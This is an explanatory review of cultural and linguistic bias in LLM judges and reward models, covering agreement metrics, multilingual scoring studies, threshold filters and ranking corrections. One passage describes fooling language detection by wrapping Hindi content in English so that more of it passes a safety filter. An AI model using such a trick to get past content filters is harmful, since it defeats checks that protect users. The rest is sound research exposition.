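# Cultural and linguistic bias in LLM judges, and whether varied prompts, fine-tuned judges or panels reduce it

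## What an LLM judge is and why its language and culture matter

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually text written by another LLM. An LLM is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text; ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Developers use judges because many qualities of a chatbot's replies, such as whether its advice is helpful, can't be checked against an answer key. People can grade the replies, but that is slow and expensive.

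Most LLM judges were trained mainly on English text, and researchers have tested them mostly in English. Developers now also use them to grade replies in Yorùbá, Nepali and Telugu. If a judge handles Yorùbá poorly, or applies American etiquette to a question about Nigerian etiquette, users can't tell from the score alone.

### How a judge works

An LLM judge is usually a general-purpose model with instructions for grading. Google's guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, published on Chrome for Developers, lists four parts: the model, its settings, a system prompt that gives it a role, and a grading prompt. The grading prompt holds the rubric (a description of what counts as good), a few worked examples and the answer to grade. The guide has the judge write its reasons before its verdict, which can make the verdict more accurate. It also recommends little or no randomness for most models,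 so that the same answer gets the same verdict each time.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and places it on a scale. In one of the guide's examples, the judge grades the slogan "YOLO with your money!" for Summit Bank, an invented family bank that wants to sound trustworthy and serious. Under the rubric, the slogan must suit the company, its customers and its tone. The verdict is FAIL, on the grounds that the slogan is too casual and risky for a family bank. Many judges instead give a number from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The guide recommends PASS and FAIL because models, like people, tend to cluster their scores in the middle or inflate them. With either format, the rubric doesn't specify whose idea of "trustworthy" the judge should apply.

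In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the question was about business etiquette in Japan. One answer recommended bowing and handing over business cards with both hands; the other recommended a deep bow with a firm handshake and warned against slurping. GPT-4, the judge, chose the first answer, calling it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 chose the other answer and called that one more detailed. Neither of its explanations addressed whether a Japanese businessperson would agree with the advice.

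When a judge compares chatbots in pairs, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chatbots. Ten chatbots, for example, make 45 pairs. Pointwise scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences between answers and can drift when someone replaces the judge with another model.

### Where the practice came from

Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and gave it its first systematic test. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, in categories from creative writing to mathematics, and had six models answer them. They compared GPT-4's choices between answers with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving ties out, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81%. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% where two models were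 nearly equal to close to 100% where one was far better.

This "over 80%" figure became the usual argument for trusting a judge. It dates from 2023, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 studies, points out that it comes from English questions. Later researchers often relied on it in other languages without testing it again in those languages.

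### Where verdicts go

Some leaderboards use LLM judges' verdicts to rank models. In June 2023, the research group LMSYS added MT-Bench scores, graded by GPT-4, to its public ranking of chatbots (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). Filters also use verdicts, such as the label "toxic", to determine whether a text reaches its reader. A filter that handles a language poorly can block harmless text in that language or let abuse through.

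LLM judges have their most far-reaching effects when they are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to one question, a grader scores each, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a judge or a reward model, a model trained to output a quality score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studies judges in this role and tracks how often all the replies to a question get the same score, because the model learns nothing from such a question. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, cites earlier work in which judges often defaulted to middling scores in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models. If judges do the same during training, replies in these languages will get the same score more often, and the new model will have less to learn from.

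A model trained on a biased judge's verdicts can also learn the wrong thing. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. One of the judges was Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers made strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

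Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama got 12 right, and the judge rejected 11 of those. On questions outside the training set, the trained Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. It would no longer name Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire, though it still named Astana for Kazakhstan. Llama still had the knowledge, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

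To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and left the others unchanged. In one version of this test, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve verdicts were "right" and 90% when all were "wrong". When a lenient judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but carried almost nothing over to new ones. A preference for long answers, however, carried over in all eight runs.

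Systematic errors are therefore the main concern, and cultural bias is systematic by definition. If a judge tends to reject correct answers about one region's customs, training with it could, by this mechanism, teach a model to avoid the subject. Nobody has shown this yet. Yue and Vance used small models and short factual answers, and in their one experiment with a different task, refusals, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

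### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is how often the judge and people give the same verdict, but it can make a poor judge look good. Suppose people rate 90 of 100 answers as good. A judge that passes every answer agrees with them on 90 but misses all 10 bad ones. For this reason, Google's guidance on auditing judges recommends measures that correct for chance, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

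The usual correction is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two, such as several judges, or one judge that grades the same answer in several languages. Suppose three judges each pass or fail four answers. The first answer gets three passes, the second three fails, the third two passes and a fail, and the fourth one pass and two fails. Every pair of judges agrees on the first two answers, and one pair in three agrees on each of the other two, so the average agreement is 0.67. Half of all the labels are passes, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about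 0.33. *Challenges and Recommendations* summarises a 2025 study by Fu and Liu, which found an average kappa of roughly 0.3 across 25 languages. A high kappa would not prove the verdicts right, since raters can agree on a mistake.

LLM judges agree with people less impressively when agreement is measured by kappa, which corrects for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, although they attribute the gap to it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% would still give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain most of the difference, because the raw figure excludes cases that people called ties. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included,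 which gives a kappa of 0.49 under the same assumption about chance.

For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use correlation and mean absolute error. Correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the judge's scores rise and fall with the people's. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, whichever is higher. Here is an invented case with four stories, scored from 1 to 5:

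| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local readers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Judge X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Judge Y | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Judge X ranks the stories perfectly but scores each one a point too low. Judge Y's scores are right on average, but it mixes up the order. Correlation alone would make Judge X look perfect, and mean absolute error alone would make the two judges look equally bad, even though they make different kinds of errors.

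Real judges show the same split between correlation and score level. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared scores from five judges, including GPT-5.5, Kimi and Gemma 4, with ratings of AI-generated stories by members of five African communities. Correlations were higher for Luo raters (0.82 to 0.89) than for Hausa raters (0.67 to 0.80), yet the judges' scores were closest to the right level for Hausa. Pairwise tests can hide an error of level completely. According to *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), if a judge adds half a point to everything in one language, the better of two answers in that language still wins.

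### Language bias and cultural bias

Language bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by the language of a text rather than its quality. For example, a judge might give a correct explanation of photosynthesis, which involves no cultural norms, a 4 in English and a 3 in a faithful Swahili translation. Cultural bias is a judge's tendency to apply one group's norms, or to miss what another group would notice. It can occur entirely in English, such as when a judge evaluates an answer about Japanese etiquette without considering what Japanese people do.

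A judge can be fluent in a language and still get the culture wrong. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared answers from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemma models with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. As the models got better at languages, their answers moved closer to those of local people in some languages, such as Portuguese, but showed no consistent trend in others. The study tested the models as survey respondents, but the same models are also used as judges.

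Cultural bias is harder to catch than linguistic bias. *Jury Duty* (2026) observes that a judge's bias is hidden in a score, whereas a biased chatbot produces text that a reader can object to. Often the score can't be checked against a fact either, because what counts as polite or fitting is a matter of interpretation.

The two biases are also hard to separate in an experiment. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models draw on different cultural context when the language of the question changes. Translating a prompt may therefore change both the judge's cultural assumptions and how well it reads the text. Calibration, meaning how high or low a judge tends to score, may also differ from one language to the next (*Does the Judge Prefer English?*, 2026).

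Judges have other known biases, and an experiment on language has to control for them. They may favour the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, the one with tidier formatting, or one that they wrote themselves. Position bias varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a good deal in Qwen 3 8B. Style may matter more than position, since Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that, across five judges, a preference for certain formatting outweighed any effect of position. If the English answer in a test is also the longer one, or the only one with bullet points, a preference for it doesn't show that the judge favours English.

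### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who call LLM judges culturally biased tend to make several claims at once.

One possible bias is that LLM judges make more errors outside English. Testing for this requires either the same content in each language or a rater group, meaning people from the culture in question whose judgements serve as the reference. Lower scores in another language are not enough evidence, because chatbots often write worse answers in that language and the judge may be right to mark them down.

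Another claim is that different judges make the same errors. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of answers will both be wrong on 4% if their errors are independent, and on 20% if their errors coincide. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the judges' verdicts answer by answer. Yue and Vance did this for four small judges from different companies. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The questions were English-language trivia, so the result is a reason to look for shared cultural errors, but not evidence of them.

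*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers often blame gaps between languages on training data that is mostly English. That is plausible, but hard to test on the judges people use, because most are proprietary and their owners do not disclose the training data. Of the 33 multilingual studies in *Challenges and Recommendations*, 26 used a model from OpenAI's GPT family. A clean test would be to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages and compare them as judges.

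The last claim is that this bias can be reduced. A user can tell the judge to answer as a member of a named culture (a persona prompt), train a smaller model further on examples of evaluation in the language concerned (a fine-tuned judge), or combine the verdicts of several judges (a panel). It is easy to show that each method changes some verdicts, but that is little evidence that it reduces bias. For example, a persona prompt could lower every score by half a point and leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

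## One answer scored in many languages

The most direct test for language bias is to translate an answer into several languages and have the same judge score every version. Because the content is the same, the scores should match, and researchers don't need to know the correct score. If the scores differ, the cause is either the judge or the translation.

Translation is a weak point of this design. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) warn in *MM-Eval*, a benchmark for judges in many languages, that machine translation adds mistakes and stilted phrasing that can affect a judge's score. A judge that marks down a clumsy Swahili translation may therefore be right to do so. The test also measures only whether scores are consistent across languages, so a judge that gave every answer 3 out of 5 would pass without being accurate.

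### Agreement across 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, a model trained specifically for many languages. The answers came from five tasks (questions about a passage, mathematics problems, translation, summaries and dialogue) that together covered 25 languages, though the dialogues were in only four. Each judge marked the answers correct or incorrect, and in a separate run graded them from 1 to 5. The instructions were always in English.

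Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so a perfect judge would accept all of them and grade each one 5. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. Their main figure of about 0.3, which later papers cite, is a little high, because the average of all the kappas in their results is 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, with averages of 0.34 and 0.23.

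These kappas are easy to misread because all the answers were correct. A judge that accepts nearly all of them has very high chance agreement, so a few stray rejections are enough to lower its kappa sharply. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers about passages, which gives a chance agreement of 0.977² + 0.023², or about 0.955. Its kappa of 0.14 therefore corresponds to actual agreement of 96%, so its verdicts differed in 4% of comparisons between two languages. Llama-3.3 had almost the same kappa, 0.15, but accepted only 53.6% of the translations. Its actual agreement was 58%, not much above the 50% expected by chance, and its verdicts differed in 42% of comparisons.

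Agreement with the English verdicts was highest for European languages. On the passage questions, Cohen's kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. For mathematics in Telugu, Llama-3.3's kappa with English was 0.002, so its verdicts on the same answer in the two languages agreed about as often as expected by chance. The judges' difficulty with mathematics may be part of the cause. Aya-Expanse accepted only 56% of the correct solutions, and Fu and Liu suggest that judges become inconsistent when they are weak at the task they are grading.

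Neither larger size nor multilingual training clearly improved consistency. Consistency showed no steady trend across versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 14-billion version was more consistent on translations than the largest. Aya-Expanse, despite its multilingual training, was about as consistent as Qwen-2.5-72B on correct-or-incorrect verdicts, but the two models also differ in size and much else, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades improved consistency modestly, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on passage questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations.

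As a remedy, Fu and Liu combined Llama-3.3, Qwen-2.5 and Aya-Expanse into a panel that decides by majority vote. They compared the panel with its least consistent member, on the reasoning that a user might pick that judge without knowing it. The panel looks less impressive next to its most consistent member. These are the kappas for correct-or-incorrect verdicts:

| Task | Least consistent member | Most consistent member | Panel |
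|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

With grades from 1 to 5, the panel never beat its most consistent member, though it came very close on translations and summaries. A panel like this protects a user who can't test the judges first, but someone who can would usually do as well or better with the best judge.

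### One threshold, different outcomes

Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so their judges could err only by scoring too low. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, a University of Cambridge study, tested whether judges score too high. It used pairs of answers, one better and one worse, in 23 languages, and compared the worse answers' scores across languages. The judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, which was trained for multilingual evaluation. The study also tested four reward models.

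The four judges gave the same answers an average score of 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models scored English lowest overall. They tended to give higher scores to languages with fewer pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web (rank correlation −0.81). GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, both released in 2025, showed the same tendency on safety questions and difficult chat questions. The gap between their highest- and lowest-scoring languages ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points.

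The researchers translated the judges' instructions along with the answers, so the language of the instructions may explain some of the judges' shift. It can't explain the shift in the reward models, which received no instructions. Translation quality could also have affected the scores. The Cambridge researchers describe the translations as professional human work, but Son and colleagues describe the same dataset, M-RewardBench, as machine-translated. Clumsy translations are unlikely to explain the higher scores, because they would more likely lower scores than raise them.

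A shift of half a point can have a large effect when a filter uses the scores. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to every score in Hindi, and a filter accepts any answer that scores at least 3. Here are five invented answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Hindi | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4 of 5 |

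The filter accepts twice as many answers in Hindi as in English. The order of the answers stays the same, so a pairwise test would not detect the difference. The effect is largest when many answers fall just below the threshold.

The Cambridge researchers measured this effect in the reward models by setting one threshold for all languages at the median score. On the difficult chat questions, acceptance rates differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages. On safety questions, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, scored the better answer higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but under the single threshold it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One of the questions was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", and the worse answer treated the premise as true. The filter blocked this answer in English, where it scored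 −4.51, but accepted it in Ukrainian, where it scored 3.57.

The pairwise accuracy of above 90% given in the paper's summary holds for only some combinations of model, language and task. On chat and safety questions, the models' averages ranged from about 80% to 91%. The main point still holds, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy exceeded 95%.

A filter can also be stricter outside English. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2024 study in which Nogara and colleagues examined Perspective API, an automated toxicity filter. The filter moderated about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

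One fix is to give each language its own threshold. The researchers did the equivalent by subtracting each language's average excess from its scores, which cut the gap in acceptance rates from 33 points to 12 on average. Part of the gap remained because subtracting a constant doesn't change how widely a language's scores spread. The spread was widest in English and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

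Separate thresholds also require software that identifies the language, and people can fool it. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. The English threshold was lower than the Hindi one because English text gets lower scores. It let through 75% of the mixed prompts, whereas each language's own threshold would let through 50%.

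### Uncertainty as a possible cause

Models generally perform worse in lower-resource languages, so it is odd that they would score them more generously. The Cambridge researchers suggest that a model is less sure what good writing looks like in such a language and therefore holds it to a looser standard. To test this, they measured how surprising each answer was to the model underlying each reward model:

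surprise = −Σ log P(token)

A token is a word or piece of a word, and P is the probability the model assigned to that token based on all the text before it. Less probable tokens add more to the total. Since the content was the same in every language, a higher total suggests that the language is harder for the model. For one model, the average total was 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew.

Languages with higher totals did get higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the reward models combined and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each one alone. The researchers also sampled five judgements of each answer from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and measured how much the five disagreed. Languages with more disagreement again got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

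Within a single language, chat answers that were less predictable to the models tended to get lower scores. But knowing the language still improved the prediction of a score in nearly every test after the researchers had accounted for predictability, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also didn't vary a judge's uncertainty to see whether its scores changed, so the link between the two remains a correlation.

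### Whether low-resource languages score higher or lower

Other studies differ on the direction of the bias. *Challenges and Recommendations* summarises a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with human raters in nine languages. When the raters disagreed with each other, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

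In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same templates. The judge, GPT-5-mini, gave each model's Estonian dialogues the lowest marks for grammar and fluency.

Son and colleagues found that scores in low-resource languages moved towards the middle of the scale. They had GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus2-8x7B and a reward model score reading tests that people had translated into 122 languages. Each test had a passage, a question and several possible answers. Good items were intact tests, while bad items combined parts of different tests and made no sense. The fewer resources a language had, the lower the good items scored and the higher the bad ones did.

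Some verdicts reversed completely between languages. Prometheus gave one good item a score of 5 out of 5 in English, praising its clear question, but a score of 1 in Malayalam, calling the question "disconnected from the passage". It gave a bad item a score of 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised a link between passage and question that didn't exist.

To summarise this loss of contrast, Son and colleagues divide the average gap between good and bad items in each language by the largest gap in any language, then average the results:

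consistency index = (1/N) × Σ (gap in language i / largest gap)

N is the number of languages. If the gaps in three languages are 4, 3 and 2 points, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. The proprietary judges, all from OpenAI, scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. If all scores in a language rise by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, so the index can't detect the kind of shift that the Cambridge researchers studied.

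The quality of the answers explains much of the disagreement. Fu and Liu scored only correct answers, so a judge could err only by scoring them too low. The Cambridge researchers scored only the worse answers, whose scores had more room to rise. Son and colleagues scored both kinds and found that scores moved both up and down.

A shift towards the middle of the scale doesn't explain everything, however, because some judges were more generous in Hindi even where their English scores were already high. On ordinary chat questions, Aya Expanse's average score for the worse answers was 4.42 out of 5 in English and 4.64 in Hindi, and Llama 3.1's was 3.87 and 4.15. If the judges had simply moved scores towards the middle, these averages should have fallen in Hindi, since the English ones were already above 3. The same data also contain signs of lost contrast, so the two effects can apparently occur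 together. One reward model picked the better chat answer 97% of the time in English but only 56% in Hebrew.

Scores may vary most between languages for answers of middling quality. In *MuRating* (2025), a paper on selecting training text for language models, GPT-4o scored matching Arabic and Spanish texts 20 times each on a scale of 1 to 10. The average scores differed most between the two languages when they were between 3 and 6, and were fairly stable at both ends of the scale. Comparing texts in pairs gave steadier results.

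Scores also depend on the task. On reasoning questions, which include mathematics and computer code, M-Prometheus and one of the Skywork reward models gave English the highest score of all 23 languages, possibly because equations and code look much the same in every language. The scoring scale seems to matter less. The Cambridge researchers found higher scores for lower-resource languages both from judges using a 1-to-5 scale and from reward models with no fixed scale. Son and colleagues also found loss of contrast in both types of model.

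"Lower-resource" also means different things in different studies. By the Cambridge paper's own classification, none of its 23 languages is low-resource, and Hindi counts as high-resource. Son and colleagues included languages with far less text available, such as Amharic. A judge may be lenient in a language it reads fairly well and close to guessing in one it barely reads. Testing this would require the same judge to score ordinary good and bad answers in both groups of languages. Evidence on the lowest-resource languages is generally scarce. Of the 33 studies in *Challenges and Recommendations*, only eight drew at least half of their languages from the low-resource group, and none covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

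The results from Hada and colleagues and from Chung and Freienthal don't establish the direction of the bias, because neither study had a judge score the same answer in several languages. Hada and colleagues compared a judge's scores with people's. Chung and Freienthal kept the writing instructions the same across languages, but the models may write worse Estonian and have deserved the low marks. Three native speakers who read 100 of the Estonian dialogues found them logical but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English.

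### Effects on rankings

Chung and Freienthal mainly wanted to know whether the six models that wrote the dialogues would rank in the same order in each language. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For grammar, readability and fluency, they report values of at least 0.70 between Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. For coherence, or whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, they report −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges can compare grammar across these languages but not coherence.

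The average coherence scores in the same paper don't fit this conclusion. In all three languages, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are the top two, Llama-3.3-70B is third, Mixtral-8x7B is fourth, and Command-R and Llama-3.1-8B are the last two. Rankings this similar would give a tau above 0.8. The order changes a lot on another measure, in which the judge tries to work out the settings used to create a dialogue, so the paper does offer some evidence of unstable rankings. But its coherence result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

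*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) ranks six LLM judges from highest to lowest by the scores they give, so the ranking reflects how generous they are, not how accurate. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-9B scored the results of 55 software tasks from 0 to 100. The language of the judge's prompt varied across eight languages, while the software stayed the same.

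Seven of the 15 pairs of judges changed order between languages by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o's scores averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 would see scores drop in English and rise in Spanish, even though the software being judged hadn't changed.

Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human ratings. For each judge and language, they estimate how far the score departs from what the judge's general generosity and the language's general score level would predict:

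excess = judge's average in the language − judge's overall average − language's average across judges + average of all scores

They then subtract the excess from that judge's scores in that language. Here is an invented example with two judges:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A before | 80 | 60 |
| Judge B before | 60 | 70 |
| Judge A after | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| Judge B after | 67.5 | 62.5 |

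Judge A scores 80 in English and averages 70 overall. English averages 70 across the two judges, and all four scores average 67.5. Judge A's excess in English is therefore 80 − 70 − 70 + 67.5 = 7.5 points. Before the correction, Judge A scored higher in English and Judge B scored higher in Spanish, but afterwards Judge A scores 5 points higher in both.

The method is designed to make the judges' order the same in every language, so more consistent rankings are to be expected. On tasks not used to calculate the correction, the average tau between languages rose from 0.65 to 0.90. A separate, more informative test compared five judges in seven languages with human preferences, and agreement rose from 68.7% to 76.6%.

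The correction can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If both judges in the example scored Spanish 10 points too high, the excesses would stay the same and so would the error. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is serious because the generosity the Cambridge researchers found was largely shared, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic ranking near the top for almost every judge and reward model. Removing a shared bias requires an outside reference, such as human ratings. The correction can also erase a real difference in skill, for example if one judge's Spanish scores stand out because it understands Spanish better than the others.

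### Dialects of English

The same kind of test can compare varieties of one language. Researchers at Dalhousie University found that LLMs can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). If a judge makes such associations, an answer could gain or lose points because of its dialect. Researchers could test this by rewriting one answer in several dialects, keeping its content the same, and comparing the scores. This would avoid some translation problems, though a clumsy imitation of a dialect could distort the result as a clumsy translation would.

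## Choosing between answers in English and other languages

Scoring answers one at a time can't show which language a judge would favour in a direct comparison. Such comparisons arise when one chatbot replies in English and another in the user's language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on these mixed-language pairs and on pairs of answers in the same language.

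### Exam questions in 15 languages

The questions come from MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Professional translators put the English original into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Arabic, Swahili and Yorùbá. Zhou and colleagues dropped questions whose options had no real text in at least one language, for example because they were bare formulas. This left 11,478 questions. They paired each correct option with the next option on the list, so every pair had a known correct verdict.

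The judges were GPT-5.1, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.3-70B, Aya-Expanse-32B and two models built for judging, Prometheus-8x7B-v2.0 and M-Prometheus-14B. Each had to reply "1" or "2", with no option to declare a tie, and was instructed to disregard the language of the answers. The researchers ran the comparisons in both orders to cancel out position bias, except for GPT-5.1 in the mixed-language test, where their budget covered only one order. GPT-5.1's results in that test may therefore include position bias.

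When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yorùbá, where Llama-3.3 and Qwen3-30B did little better than chance. The amount of available text can't fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more text online. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a language's closeness to English also matters.

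The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the social and cultural content of those subjects. Wording may matter as much, since a psychology answer depends on exact phrasing, while numbers and symbols stay the same in translation. The correct answers come from an English-language exam, so the gap doesn't measure how well a judge knows local norms.

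A judge that processes Yorùbá poorly will choose badly between two Yorùbá answers, but this low accuracy doesn't show a preference against Yorùbá, because both answers are in the same language.

### English against another language

In the mixed-language test, one answer was in English and the other in a second language, such as Swahili. The question could be in either language, and so could the right answer, which gives four versions of each comparison. Zhou and colleagues measure a judge's preference for English while keeping the language of the question fixed:

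English preference = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

A judge that always picks English is right 100% of the time in one case and 0% in the other, so its preference is 100 points. A perfect judge has a preference of 0, and so does one that guesses at random. Here is an invented example:

| Language of the question | Accuracy when English is right | Accuracy when Swahili is right | English preference |
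|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Swahili | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

When the question is in English, this judge picks the English answer in 90% of the pairs where that answer is right and in 40% of the pairs where it is wrong. Overall, it picks the English answer in 65% of pairs, although the English answer is right in only half of them.

Part of that preference may come from the judge favoring answers in the same language as the question, which would help the English answer in the first row and the Swahili answer in the second. If this effect adds to a separate preference for English, averaging the two rows cancels it. The judge in the example then has a 20-point preference for English itself, and matching the question's language adds or subtracts 10 points.

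Zhou and colleagues calculated the same average, which they call the answer effect, and found it mostly positive. This is their best evidence that judges favour English. They also report that the answer's language matters more than the question's when both answers are in the same language. But their formulas for that comparison seem to have their labels swapped, so the mixed-language result is safer to rely on.

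When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer. When it was in the other language, Aya-Expanse still almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language, and the original Prometheus's preference varied by language. M-Prometheus therefore seems to favor the language of the question rather than English. It was the most accurate open judge in English but not in other languages, possibly because it was trained only on same-language pairs.

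Preferring an answer in the same language as the question is often sensible, since someone who asks a question in Spanish usually wants a reply in Spanish. In this test it was still an error, because the instructions ruled it out. In mixed pairs with French or Portuguese, every judge was also more accurate when the question was in that language than when it was in English.

### Whether familiarity explains the preference

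A judge might favour English answers merely because it finds them more predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges tend to give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, whichever model wrote it. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, like the total surprise in the Cambridge study, but it is based on the average per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token))

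Here n is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter.

Zhou and colleagues needed to separate the perplexity of an answer's content from that of its style. They first had the judge answer each question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the right and wrong options in the judge's phrasing, and the researchers measured perplexity only on the tokens that carried the answer. If a judge would write "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the wrong version might be "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and only the city names would be measured.

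They then fitted two equations to the judge's choices:

preference = a + b × difference in perplexity

preference = a + b × difference in perplexity + a separate term for each language

Preference here is the log of the ratio of the judge's probability of replying "1" to its probability of replying "2". If familiarity fully explained this preference, the language terms in the second equation would not explain any more of it.

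The language terms improved the prediction, most for Yorùbá and much less for Chinese. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its choices (the correlation squared). At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus favoured an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

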